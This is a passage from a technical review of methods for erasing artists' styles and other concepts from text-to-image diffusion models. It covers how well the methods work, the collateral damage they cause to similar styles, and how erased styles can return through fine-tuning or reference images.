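A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and change the model's internal activity each time it makes a picture. Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts do this by adjusting the noise predictions, while SAeUron and CAPE change the activity of particular layers. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) changes activity in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the picture separately after the attention layers have combined information from different positions.

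ActErase first runs the model with a prompt that mentions Van Gogh and with an unrelated prompt, recording the activity for both. It gives each part of the activity an importance score for the unrelated prompt, $I_s$, and for the Van Gogh prompt, $I_t$. It then marks the parts that matter more for Van Gogh and replaces only those:

$$M=(I_s\ge\tau)\wedge(I_s<I_t),\qquad x_p=M\odot x_{\text{avg}}+(1-M)\odot x_t$$

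Here $M$ is 1 for the marked parts and 0 elsewhere, $\tau$ is a threshold, $x_t$ is the activity for the Van Gogh prompt, $x_{\text{avg}}$ is the average activity recorded for the unrelated prompt, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Suppose three entries are 4, 1 and 2 with Van Gogh's name and average 1, 1 and 3 without it. If the importance scores are the differences, 3, 0 and −1, and the threshold is 0.5, ActErase replaces only the first entry, and the result is 1, 1, 2.

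The mask strongly affects image quality. In a test on nudity, replacing the activity everywhere raised the FID (lower is better) from 17.0 to 84.6, but with a suitable mask the FID was 16.7.

To test style erasure, Sun and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a classifier that ranks the most likely artists for a picture. Before erasure, the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for 80 per cent of 50 pictures and in the top five for 96 per cent. After erasure with ActErase, these figures fell to 0 and 10 per cent. The classifier still ranked Van Gogh first for 2 per cent of the pictures after erasure with UCE, and for 36 per cent after ESD.

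ActErase also scored 0 per cent for Leonardo da Vinci, but so did the original model, because the classifier never ranked Leonardo first for its images. This score therefore could not show that the erasure worked. The share of images for which the classifier placed Leonardo in its top five did fall, from 26 to 2 per cent.

Of all these methods, ActErase and ESD-u come closest to acting on the look itself, because they intervene where the image network builds the picture rather than where it processes the name. In principle, they could suppress the look even when a prompt only describes it. But other styles probably also depend on some of the activity they change, so they risk affecting the shared skills too. ActErase is also less suited to open models, because anyone who downloads the model can skip the replacement step.

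### Faster edits, and edits made on request

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, blame the weaknesses of UCE on how it changes the weights. Its edit amounts to adding a correction to the old table, which usually changes the columns' directions, their lengths and the angles between them. In a small experiment with the prompt "cat", halving the weights hardly affected the cats. Rotating all the columns together changed what the model drew, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. Sun and colleagues concluded that an edit should rotate all the columns together, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

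Their method, OCE, therefore multiplies the old table by a matrix $P$ that can only rotate or reflect. In the simplest version, $P$ minimises

$$\big\|PWC_1-WC_*\big\|^2+\big\|PWC_0-WC_0\big\|^2,\qquad P^{T}P=I$$

where the columns of $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$ are the embeddings of the erased names, their substitutes and the preserved names. This is UCE's goal with the extra condition that $P$ must be a rotation or reflection. It also has an exact solution. If $A=[WC_1,WC_0]$ holds the present outputs and $B=[WC_*,WC_0]$ the wanted ones, the program factorises $BA^{T}$ into $U\Sigma V^{T}$, a standard operation called singular value decomposition, and sets $P=UV^{T}$. To erase many names at once, OCE stops matching each name to its own substitute and works with the directions that the names span as a group.

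OCE erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor. A face detector recognised them in 99 per cent of pictures before the edit and 3 per cent afterwards. Recognition of 100 other celebrities fell only from 98 to 94 per cent. MACE took half an hour and left 8 per cent recognisable.

It is unclear whether OCE could erase 100 artists as cleanly. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of erasing a celebrity was much more concentrated in one layer than the effect of erasing a style. A face is also much easier to check than a style. Sun and colleagues erased only three artists, one at a time. ESD reduced the match with the prompt more than OCE did for Van Gogh and Monet, and slightly less for Picasso. OCE disturbed unrelated pictures less for all three.

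Another recent method produces a new edit for every prompt. In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. They first used ESD to make adapters that erase 14 concepts: nudity, ten kinds of object, and the styles of Van Gogh, Leonardo and Picasso. The hypernetwork then learned to produce a suitable adapter from the text of a prompt. If a prompt mentions none of the 14 concepts, the adapter should change almost nothing.

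With HyperErase, the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for 16 per cent of the pictures, compared with 74 per cent before erasure and 22 per cent with ESD alone. Van Gogh was still in the top five for 48 per cent. The hypernetwork erases about as well as ESD, which is not surprising because it imitates ESD's edits.

HyperErase can't yet erase an arbitrary artist on request. To erase McKernan, for example, a developer would first have to make ESD adapters for McKernan and then train the hypernetwork on them. Adding artists one after another also risks undoing earlier erasures. After the hypernetwork learned to erase Van Gogh and then the other 13 concepts, the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for 84 per cent of the pictures, more than before any erasure.

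### Do the methods work on newer models?

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are built on transformers and have no separate cross-attention layers for UCE or OCE to edit. Sun and colleagues adapted OCE to FLUX by editing layers that take in the text embeddings. They show examples in which Van Gogh's style disappears while Monet's and Picasso's remain.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) describes BLOCK, a method designed for such models from the start. It also works on Infinity, an autoregressive image generator. In all these models, information from the text encoder must pass through a small layer to reach the image network. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the layer's output instead of its own input. Training the transcoder requires only prompts, because the text encoder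 and the original layer can run without generating any images.

BLOCK then finds the transcoder's features that respond to "Van Gogh" and redirects them. On FLUX, it removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the methods Kumar and colleagues compared it with. Because of its position in the model, BLOCK can act only on what the text encoder passes on. A description of Van Gogh's brushwork goes through the same layer but may activate different features than his name does.

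Such tests are still unusual. The main experiments on OCE and HyperErase use Stable Diffusion 1.4, and those on ActErase use version 1.5. These older models make it easy to compare a new method with ESD and UCE, but they have only one text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 combines several, so a name may reach its image network by more than one route. A newer model that follows long descriptions more closely would also make it easier for users to get around a blocked name by describing the style.

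Sun and colleagues tried ActErase on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, and HyperErase on FLUX, but only to erase nudity. Those results are a poor guide to how well either method would erase a style. A detector can count exposed body parts, but no comparable detector exists for most artists' styles. In the original ESD experiments, erasing nudity and erasing styles also needed edits to different layers.

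## What else is lost when a style is erased?

Erasing one artist's style can also make a model worse at imitating other artists' styles and drawing ordinary subjects, and can lower the general quality of the model's pictures. The erasure method ESD caused a good deal of this collateral damage in MACE's 100-artist test.

Erasing an artist's style most affects the artists who resemble them. Painters share features for ordinary reasons. Rembrandt taught his style to his students, Monet and Sisley belonged to the same movement, McKernan uses watercolour like thousands of other illustrators, and Levitan and Shishkin both painted birches. Because the model uses the same weights to imitate all of them, an edit that weakens the soft watercolour edges in its imitations of McKernan can also weaken them in its imitations of other watercolourists.

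### The UnlearnCanvas benchmark

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, reviewed ten erasure methods and found that none of the original papers had measured how well a model could still produce other styles after one was erased. To measure this, they built a benchmark from 400 Pexels photographs, 20 for each of 20 subjects such as dogs, towers and waterfalls. They used Fotor, an online photo editor, to redraw every photograph in each of 60 styles, which gave them 24,000 pictures with a known subject and style.

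Next they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on these pictures and trained a classifier to recognise the subjects and styles. To test a method, they erase one style, generate new pictures and calculate three percentages:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures prompted with the erased style that the classifier does not assign to that style.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures prompted with other styles that it assigns to the right style.
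- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures in which it recognises the right subject.

Higher is better for all three. The table gives the averages for five of the nine methods tested. EraseDiff and SalUn both retrain the model, but SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the target.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Subjects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
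| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| EraseDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Concept ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

ESD and UCE seem equally good at removing styles, but UCE also lost about half of the subjects. The set-up may have put UCE at a disadvantage. UCE needs a substitute for each erased name, and Zhang and colleagues used the next style in alphabetical order, so "Monet" became "Mosaic". Bui and colleagues had found that unrelated substitutes do more harm than close ones.

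Zhang and colleagues conclude that subjects are harder to preserve than other styles. In the style tests, this was true of six of the nine methods. The other three, ESD, EraseDiff and SalUn, damaged other styles more than they damaged subjects.

The loss also builds up as more styles are erased. When Zhang and colleagues erased six styles one after another, ESD's average retention of the remaining styles and subjects fell from 77 per cent after the first erasure to 13 per cent after the sixth. UCE's fell from 81 per cent after the first to 29 per cent after the second. A developer who edited the model each time another artist complained could badly damage it within a few requests. Erasing all the styles at once may be safer, since UCE erased 100 artists together with little harm when it was also set to preserve 900 others.

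### Software styles and painters' styles

Only three of the 60 styles are named after painters: Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. The rest include movements such as Cubism, media such as crayon and watercolour, and effects such as Neon Lines, Meteor Shower and Glowing Sunset.

Software also makes each style much more uniform than a painter's work. The benchmark's Van Gogh style is a single effect applied to 400 photographs, while Van Gogh himself painted both bright landscapes and dull brown shoes. The classifier recognised 99.9 per cent of the UnlearnCanvas test pictures, compared with 85.4 per cent for a similar classifier on real paintings from WikiArt. Zhang and colleagues consider this uniformity an advantage because it makes the measurements precise, but it also makes the styles easier to separate.

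Every style in the benchmark also uses the same 400 compositions, so no style includes a choice of subject. A Corot style, if there were one, could not include his preference for partly cloudy skies. The figures for subject retention are therefore probably a best case.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on ten of these styles, with 5,000 pictures per style. According to the classifier, ACE and RECELER removed all ten styles completely. ACE also kept 98 per cent of the other styles and 95 per cent of the subjects.

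The paper's own proposal is to choose the starting noise for each training step more carefully. As an erasure proceeds, much of the random noise no longer leads to the unwanted style, so training on it achieves little and may damage something else. The program therefore generates 20 pictures from different noise and has CLIP score each from 0 to 1 for the style. It gives picture $i$, with score $a_i$, the weight

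$$w_i=\frac{a_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j a_j+\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures and $\gamma$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With four pictures scoring 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, the average is 0.3 and the weights are about 2.7, 1.3, 0 and 0. The model then trains on only the four pictures with the highest weights. For all four methods, this raised the retention of other styles and of subjects by between one and three percentage points.

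In a second paper, *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tried the same four methods, along with Bui and colleagues' Adaptive Guided Erasure, on SD-Turbo, a model that makes a picture in a single step. They erased styles the model had learned in its original training: those of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, and seven general styles, including Impressionism, Baroque and Pop Art.

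The two papers share most of their authors but define "unlearning accuracy" in opposite ways. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, like UnlearnCanvas, defines it as the share of pictures in which the classifier no longer detects the style, so 100 per cent is best. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* defines it as the share in which the classifier still detects the style, so 0 is best. The table uses the second definition for both papers.

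| Method | UnlearnCanvas: target still found | UnlearnCanvas: other styles kept | SD-Turbo: target still found | SD-Turbo: other styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5% | 81.3% | 26.1% | 58.7% |
| EAP | 4.8% | 83.0% | 31.8% | 68.1% |
| RECELER | 0% | 84.1% | 19.2% | 58.6% |
| ACE | 0% | 98.0% | 31.1% | 81.9% |

Before any erasure, the classifier found the right style in 87.1 per cent of SD-Turbo's pictures. Komaei Koma and colleagues also trained a version of each erasure method on noise they had optimised to bring the style back. Across all ten versions, the classifier still found the target style in 6.4 to 31.8 per cent of pictures, and retention of the other nine styles ranged from 55.2 to 82.4 per cent. The version that removed the target style most thoroughly also had the worst retention.

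The results behind these averages differ greatly between styles. When ESD targeted Fauvism or Pointillism, the classifier never found the targeted style in the pictures. When it targeted Monet or Impressionism, the classifier still found Monet in 88 per cent of pictures and Impressionism in 98 per cent. One guess is that SD-Turbo's ordinary paintings look rather Impressionist, so a picture can still resemble a Monet after his name has lost its effect.

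The two tests used different models and classifiers, so the choice of styles may not explain the whole gap between them. But selective erasure is possible in SD-Turbo. When the same methods erased objects from it, the classifier found the target in less than half a per cent of pictures, and ESD reduced recognition of the other objects only from 84.6 to 80.2 per cent. Those ten objects, which include a church, a golf ball and a parachute, have far less in common than Monet, Impressionism and Pointillism do.

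### Are the closest neighbours hit hardest?

An average over all the other styles can hide serious harm to a few. If an edit ruins the five styles closest to McKernan's and leaves 95 others untouched, average retention falls by only five points.

The SD-Turbo figures show that the damage can spread widely. When ESD erased Monet, average recognition of the other nine styles fell from 85.7 to 58.6 per cent, a combined loss of about 244 points. Impressionism started at 95 per cent, so it can account for at most 95 of those points. The other eight styles therefore lost at least 149 points between them, an average of about 19 each. These averages don't show whether Impressionism lost more than Pop Art.

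Tests on dog breeds provide clearer evidence of how erasing one concept affects closely related ones. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) erased one breed at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how well the model still drew the other 93. Those breeds scored 100 per cent before each erasure.

| Method | Other breeds kept after erasing the Chesapeake Bay retriever | Other breeds kept after erasing the bluetick hound |
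|---|---|---|
| MACE | 43% | 46% |
| UCE | 49% | 57% |
| ESD-x | 50% | 67% |
| ESD-u | 42% | 48% |

By contrast, when UCE erased one of the ten very different objects from the same model, Komaei Koma and colleagues found no loss among the other nine, whose average recognition was 78.2 per cent before and 79.8 per cent after. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a slight change can turn one dog breed into another but not a church into a golf ball. Still, UCE's losses among dogs are very large and fit the result of Bui and colleagues' spaniel test.

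The same measurement would be difficult for painters from a single tradition. Erasing Levitan's style would put Shishkin's at particular risk, but CSD can't reliably distinguish their paintings even before an erasure, so it couldn't show whether Shishkin's style had survived. Collateral loss is likely to be greatest among similar artists, and the usual scores are least reliable for them.

### Would better localisation remove the loss?

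Part of the loss comes from imprecise edits, and a method that located the style more precisely would avoid it. On the same ten UnlearnCanvas styles, ACE kept 98 per cent of the other styles and ESD only 81 per cent, so much of ESD's damage was unnecessary.

Pham and colleagues trace some of the damage to the prompts used in training. A picture of Barack Obama may also contain a business suit or an American flag. If training pushes the whole picture towards something generic, the model may lose suits and flags too. Pham and colleagues therefore use pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept being erased, such as one for a fox in Van Gogh's style and one for the same fox without that style.

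After ESD erased five objects, recognition of other objects was 47 per cent with the ordinary method and 73 per cent with the paired prompts. Varying the prompts without pairing them lowered it to 35 per cent. For artists' styles, pairing improved most measures of preservation for four of five methods and made no overall difference for the fifth, UCE. It improved erasure for only two methods and weakened it for two others, so some of the gain in preservation came with less complete erasure.

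The method that Shi and colleagues propose, NLCE, protects a concept's neighbours explicitly. It multiplies the tables of weights in the cross-attention layers by

$$P=(I-\beta P_F)+\gamma P_N P_F$$

Here $P_F$ picks out the part of an embedding that lies along the target's directions, and $P_N$ does the same for the neighbours' directions. The first term removes only the target's part of the embedding. The second term restores whatever the removed part had in common with the neighbours. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each step. NLCE then finds regions of the picture that still respond to the target and sets the activity there to zero.

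Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for soft edges, which many illustrators use, and one for a trait unique to McKernan. McKernan's embedding is (3, 4). With $\beta=\gamma=1$, the first term reduces it to (0, 0) and the second restores (3, 0), so only the soft edges remain.

NLCE kept 79 per cent of the other breeds after erasing the retriever and 76 per cent after erasing the bluetick, more than any other method in the comparison. The classifier still detected the retriever in 16 per cent of pictures, though. NLCE protects similar concepts by leaving the features they share with the erased concept in the model. This hardly matters with dogs, because a hound without the bluetick's markings is no longer a bluetick. It could matter more with artistic styles, because McKernan might also object to the model keeping the soft edges and bright greens that McKernan's style shares with others.

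Shi and colleagues tested NLCE on McKernan and Van Gogh, using a set of ten artists and asking GPT-5 to identify the styles. They report that it balanced removal and preservation better than other methods did. However, the artists to be preserved when McKernan was erased included Rembrandt, Caravaggio and Andy Warhol, whose work looks nothing like McKernan's. Preserving Rembrandt's style is weak evidence that the method would also preserve the style of an illustrator such as Kirbi Fagan.

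They also left styles out of their stage-by-stage analysis, arguing that artistic style "lacks localized or neighbor-structured semantics". A style is indeed rarely confined to one region of a picture, but styles do have close neighbours, as the disputes over whether paintings are by Rembrandt or his pupils show.

To remove the loss completely, better localisation would have to erase a combination of features while preserving each feature on its own. UnlearnCanvas tests this with targets such as "dogs in Van Gogh style". ESD removed 91 per cent of these combinations, but the style survived in only 5 per cent of pictures of other subjects, and the subject in only 15 per cent of pictures in other styles. SalUn preserved the style in 62 per cent and the subject in 71 per cent, but removed only 42 per cent of the combinations. The test is rather harsh, because it counts a removal as successful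 only if the classifier finds neither the dog nor the style. Even so, ESD plainly destroyed the individual features along with the combination, and McKernan's style may well be a combination of this kind.

The best retention figures may also come from edits that change very little. The prompts in these style tests name the style, so a method can score well by breaking only the link between the name and the look, which may leave neighbouring styles almost untouched. In the dog-breed tests, ESD-x, which acts mainly on the name, did less harm to other breeds than ESD-u. So there is evidence that better methods can greatly reduce accidental damage, but not that they can remove a shared feature from one artist's style while keeping it in everyone else's.

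### Who has a claim to a shared feature?

If McKernan asks for removal and the developer erases everything that makes a picture look like a McKernan, the model will probably lose part of Fagan's style too. Fagan might welcome that, since many artists don't want a model to imitate them. But another illustrator with a similar style might use the model to draft their own work, and would lose a useful tool because of someone else's request.

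A request from an imitator would be even stranger, because it could also remove the original artist's style. Cuno Amiet copied a Van Gogh, and if an artist who worked entirely in that manner asked a developer to remove "my style", the model could lose much of Van Gogh's. On Hopkins and Riggle's account of ownership, the imitator has a weak claim because somebody else created the manner. A pupil's claim is harder to judge. Some of Rembrandt's pupils developed his manner into their own, so they may own part of what a developer would erase. The model's weights don't record who introduced a feature, so the developer would have to rely on art historians, who have disagreed for more than a century about which paintings are Rembrandt's.

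The more painters adopt the innovations of a movement's founder, the more harm a developer does by removing those innovations from a model. Fulfilling one request to remove all of Monet's style would also remove features that the whole Impressionist movement uses. To protect the other Impressionists' styles, the developer would have to remove less of Monet's style than they would for a painter whom nobody followed.

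The developer also has to decide which neighbours to protect. NLCE automatically compiles a list from the titles of Wikipedia articles and discards those with few page views. For painters, such a list would tend to include Monet and leave out an illustrator with a small following, who would also be less likely to find out that the model had changed.

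## Does an erased style stay erased?

A developer who prompts an edited model with "Kelly McKernan" and sees no sign of McKernan's style in the pictures still cannot tell whether the model has lost the style or only stopped linking it to the name. In the second case, the style is probably easier to bring back.

### Steering away and destroying

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two things an edit could do. It could steer the model away from Van Gogh's style, so that his name no longer produces swirling skies even though the model can still generate them. Or it could destroy the model's ability to generate them. His name would then still guide the model toward his style, but the model would produce only the nearest thing it still could.

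They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD and UCE. Some of the others attack the ability directly. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the weights so that the model gets worse at producing the concept. The task vector method first trains a copy of the model to produce the concept more readily, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{c}-\theta)$$

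Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $\theta_c$ is the copy's weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If training the copy raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, that weight becomes 0.47 in the edited model when $\alpha=1$. Another method, STEREO, searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.

All of these methods looked successful when the prompt just named the erased concept. The table shows how often a classifier still found that concept, how often it recognised unrelated concepts, and how Lu and colleagues interpret six of the methods after several more tests.

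| Method | Erased concept found | Unrelated concepts recognised | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% | Steers away |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% | Steers away |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% | Steers away |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 60.4% | Mixed |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% | Mixed |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% | Destroys |

Destroying a concept did more harm to unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues grouped ESD-u with ESD-x, which is surprising because ESD-u changes layers outside cross-attention and so seemed to act on the concept's look as well as its name. ESD-u also left less of the concept behind than ESD-x in some tests.

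After gradient ascent or the task vector edit, a model tended to produce one consistent replacement for what had been erased, whereas after ESD its pictures varied more. For painters, a consistent replacement could cause the same problem as a close substitute, since every request for Levitan might produce a picture in Shishkin's style.

Only three of the 13 concepts were styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). The other ten were objects such as churches and golf balls, so the averages mostly reflect results for objects. Lu and colleagues also ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's related style, and they say no current method gives a developer that much control.

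Several research groups have made erased styles reappear in edited models. Establishing how much of a style an edited model retains is harder. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six erasure methods with full access to the original and edited models. Counting the better result from two versions of their test, they met their criterion for restoring a concept in 26 of 28 combinations of method and concept for objects and nudity, but in only 5 of 19 for styles. All five involved Georges Seurat's style. The styles of Monet, Van Gogh and the German Expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner were not restored in any combination.

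The edits had not necessarily destroyed those three styles, since a different test brought back some of their brushwork. The successes are also uncertain, because the audit uses information from the original model and may supply part of what it then finds. The Seurat results also depended on whether the detector could answer "pointillism" instead, so the audit may have restored that general style rather than Seurat's own. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information about a concept remains after erasure.

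### What later training can undo

An erased concept can also come back by accident. People who download an open model often train it further on their own pictures, and *Unstable Unlearning* reported in 2024 that this could revive concepts unrelated to those pictures. In one example, a model with automobiles erased drew one when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. With ESD, the problem grew sharply as more concepts were erased, which is a bad sign for a developer who wants to remove many artists' styles.

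Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then trained the edited models on four pictures of a dog. For models edited with ESD, one measure of how often guns reappeared rose from 2 to 24 per cent after training with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. It rose only to 6 per cent with a LoRA adapter. For models edited with UCE, it rose from 8 to 10 per cent with either kind of training.

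Li and colleagues explain this in terms of attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. Ordinary training changes some heads much less than others. After the later training, these stable heads were closer to their original state than the rest, so an erasure stored in them may not last. Li and colleagues therefore propose SHACE, which freezes the 30 most stable heads during the erasure and makes the edit elsewhere. After DreamBooth training, the gun measure rose from 0 to 6 per cent with SHACE, compared with 0 to 34 per cent when no heads were frozen.

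Freezing heads clearly helped, but the figures support the explanation less well. Freezing 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, kept the measure at 4 per cent. Freezing the stable heads, as SHACE does, worked better only against deliberate attempts to get the gun back, which succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the other two choices. The detailed comparison is about guns, although Li and colleagues report that SHACE also works for Van Gogh's style.

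No existing erasure method, including SHACE, has a general guarantee against someone training the model on the erased concept. Such a guarantee seems unlikely for styles, because a model may be able to learn a style from a few pictures even if its original training included no art.

### A model trained on photographs

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, tested this by building a model that starts without any painter's style. They began with a large collection of photographs and discarded those whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". They then used CLIP to discard photographs whose content matched such words. This left 9.11 million captioned photographs. They estimate that more than 191 million of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, about a third, contain art.

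One of the researchers looked through 10,000 of the photographs left after filtering and found some kind of art in 71, or about 0.7 per cent. More than half of these showed sculptures, and none showed paintings. At that rate, the full collection would include about 65,000 images containing art. Although the sample had no paintings, the full collection could plausibly still contain up to about 2,700, probably spread across many artists.

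Ren and colleagues trained the image network from scratch on these photographs. They also replaced CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from pictures, with one trained only on text. In their test, the resulting model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, could not produce Van Gogh's style from any prompt, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 could.

They then chose 17 painters from WikiArt and trained an adapter for each on between 9 and 50 paintings, with an average of about 22. Training tries to make this quantity small:

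$$\big\|\epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(X_t,C^*,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2+w\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(X_t,C,t)-\epsilon_\theta(X_t,C,t)\big\|^2$$

$\theta$ stands for the frozen weights, $\theta'$ for the adapter, and $X_t$ for a painting with noise added. The caption $C$ describes only what the painting shows, and $C^*$ adds a made-up word for the style. The first term is ordinary training on the paintings. The second penalises the adapter for changing the model's predictions when the made-up word is missing, so that the word represents what makes the paintings different. If the prediction for a plain caption drifts from 0.20 to 0.25, then with $w=50$, the value used in the paper, the penalty is 50 × 0.05² = 0.125. In a test that restyled photographs, leaving out the penalty lowered the style score from 0.29 to 0.14.

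For the main test, Ren and colleagues generated new pictures from 500 prompts in each style and measured their CSD similarity to the painter's real works. They also tried StyleAligned, a method that takes a style from an example picture without training.

| How the style reached the model | Model | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on 9 to 50 paintings | Blank Canvas | 0.34 |
| Artist's name in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.22 |
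| StyleAligned | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.47 |
| StyleAligned | Blank Canvas | 0.22 |

People saw three real works by a painter and chose which of two generated pictures matched the style better. They chose Blank Canvas with its adapter over Stable Diffusion prompted with the painter's name 76.2 per cent of the time, but over StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion only 31.5 per cent of the time.

The 76.2 per cent figure comes from an unequal comparison, since one model had just trained on the painter's works and the other was given only the painter's name. Ren and colleagues compared the models more fairly by adding the same kind of adapter to both and using them to restyle photographs. People liked the two models' results about equally, so training on 191 million pictures containing art had given Stable Diffusion little or no advantage. The StyleAligned scores show that training on art still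 helps when a model has to pick up a style without further training.

The style scores are hard to interpret on their own. Real works by the same painter can score low, as Levitan's do, or high, as Goya's do. Ren and colleagues also did not check whether the imitations were closer to the right painter than to a similar one. They chose painters with distinct styles and paintings that were consistent with one another, so an artist with more varied work might be harder to learn. Blank Canvas also followed the prompts less closely than Stable Diffusion did.

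The adapter method also worked on the style of Alan Kenny, a living painter who gave permission to train on 11 of his works. Kenny said that if the generated pictures appeared online, people who knew his work would take them for his. He found the composition weak but recognised his gradations of colour and shape, and he called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

Ren and colleagues estimated which training images had most influenced a model's imitations of painters. The top five for an imitation of Picasso were all his own paintings, while the top images for imitations of Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein were photographs. These estimates are approximate, but they suggest that a model can learn much of what it needs to imitate a painter's look, such as colour, edges and simple shapes, from photographs of ordinary scenes.

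Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, had already produced painterly pictures using only photographs for training. Their program had to depict a scene with a limited number of simulated brushstrokes, from which a second network could reconstruct the photograph. These constraints produced a style. They consider this proof that the program did not plagiarise any human style. It does rule out copying from the training pictures, but the result could still look like the work of a painter who had faced similar constraints.

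*Opt-In Art* suggests that a style is hard to keep out of an open model. An adapter learned a style from about 22 paintings on average, far fewer than Verma and colleagues' threshold for imitation by name, even though the base model, Blank Canvas, had been trained on almost no art. An edit that erases one artist can therefore hardly prevent an adapter from restoring the style. At most, it could make the style as hard to restore as it is to teach to Blank Canvas. Ren and colleagues didn't run their test on a model with an erased style, so it is unclear how close any erasure method comes to that limit.

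### Five mismatches

Retraining without an artist's work can also fail when nobody adds the work back. Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between what people want from machine unlearning and what it can do:

- Suppression does not replace removal. If a law requires a developer to leave certain pictures out of the training data, a filter on the output does not satisfy it.
- Removal does not guarantee suppression. A model trained without a picture can still produce something like it from what it learned elsewhere.
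- A model is not the same as its outputs. A user can put information into the prompt that the developer had taken out of the model.
- A model is not the same as what people do with its outputs. An ordinary generated watercolour becomes a fake McKernan if someone sells it under McKernan's name.
- Removing or suppressing one thing tends to affect others, in ways that nobody can fully predict.

CommonCanvas, a family of image generators, is an example of removing material from the training data without suppressing it in the output. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), its makers used about 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. The training data included no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs in which he appears. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model drew a recognisable Mickey,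 which a court might find substantially similar to Disney's. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) reports that the same family of models also produces SpongeBob SquarePants.

A model can learn a cartoon character by accident more easily than a painter's style, because the character has one fixed design that a few photographs can convey. Another program also wrote CommonCanvas's captions and may have supplied Mickey's name. But a model could learn a famous painter's style in much the same way, from photographs of posters, murals and exhibition walls. This is less likely for McKernan, whose work appears in the background of far fewer photographs.

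The developer also has to decide exactly what to remove. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spider-Man. Removing only the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween, while removing everything related to him could include comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue. Ren and colleagues avoided the problem by removing almost all art. If a developer did the same to satisfy McKernan, the model would lose every other painter's style too.

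### When the style arrives with the request

Many current models accept a picture along with the written prompt, so a user can upload one of McKernan's paintings and ask for a new scene in the same style. An erasure that works on McKernan's name has no effect on this request, because the request doesn't include the name. Bogen and colleagues cite the word "ununlearning" for the general problem of user prompts that reintroduce what a developer has removed.

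The artists' low ratings in Dinu and colleagues' study suggest that a single reference picture may not convey a whole style. The model's training also matters, since StyleAligned scored less than half as well on Blank Canvas as on Stable Diffusion. An edit that destroyed enough of the model's shared ability to render paint and colour would presumably make reference pictures less useful too, but it would damage the model's other styles.

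A developer could instead check each uploaded picture and refuse those that look like McKernan's. This requires a program that can recognise McKernan's work, which somebody has to build from the paintings or from information about them. Bogen and colleagues point out the same difficulty with Spider-Man: a filter that blocks him has to be able to identify him. The developer may have removed the style from the model, but the system as a whole still contains information about it. An artist who mainly wants the imitations to stop might accept this, though one who never agreed to any use of the paintings might not.

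### Hosted services and open models

These difficulties may matter less for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. It can check the prompt, any reference picture and the finished image, as OpenAI already does in part, and update the checks when users find a way around them. If hardly any imitations reach users, whether the model could still imitate McKernan's style makes little practical difference to them.

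Alkhatib and colleagues argue for judging deployed systems by their outputs. They argue that comparing an edited model's weights with a retrained model's reveals little, because small changes in weights can have large effects. When they altered five image classifiers' weights by at most 2 per cent overall, accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 percentage points. They also cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, a developer could forge a training record to make it look as though the model had never used some data. Even a genuinely retrained model can produce what its developer tried to exclude, as CommonCanvas illustrates.

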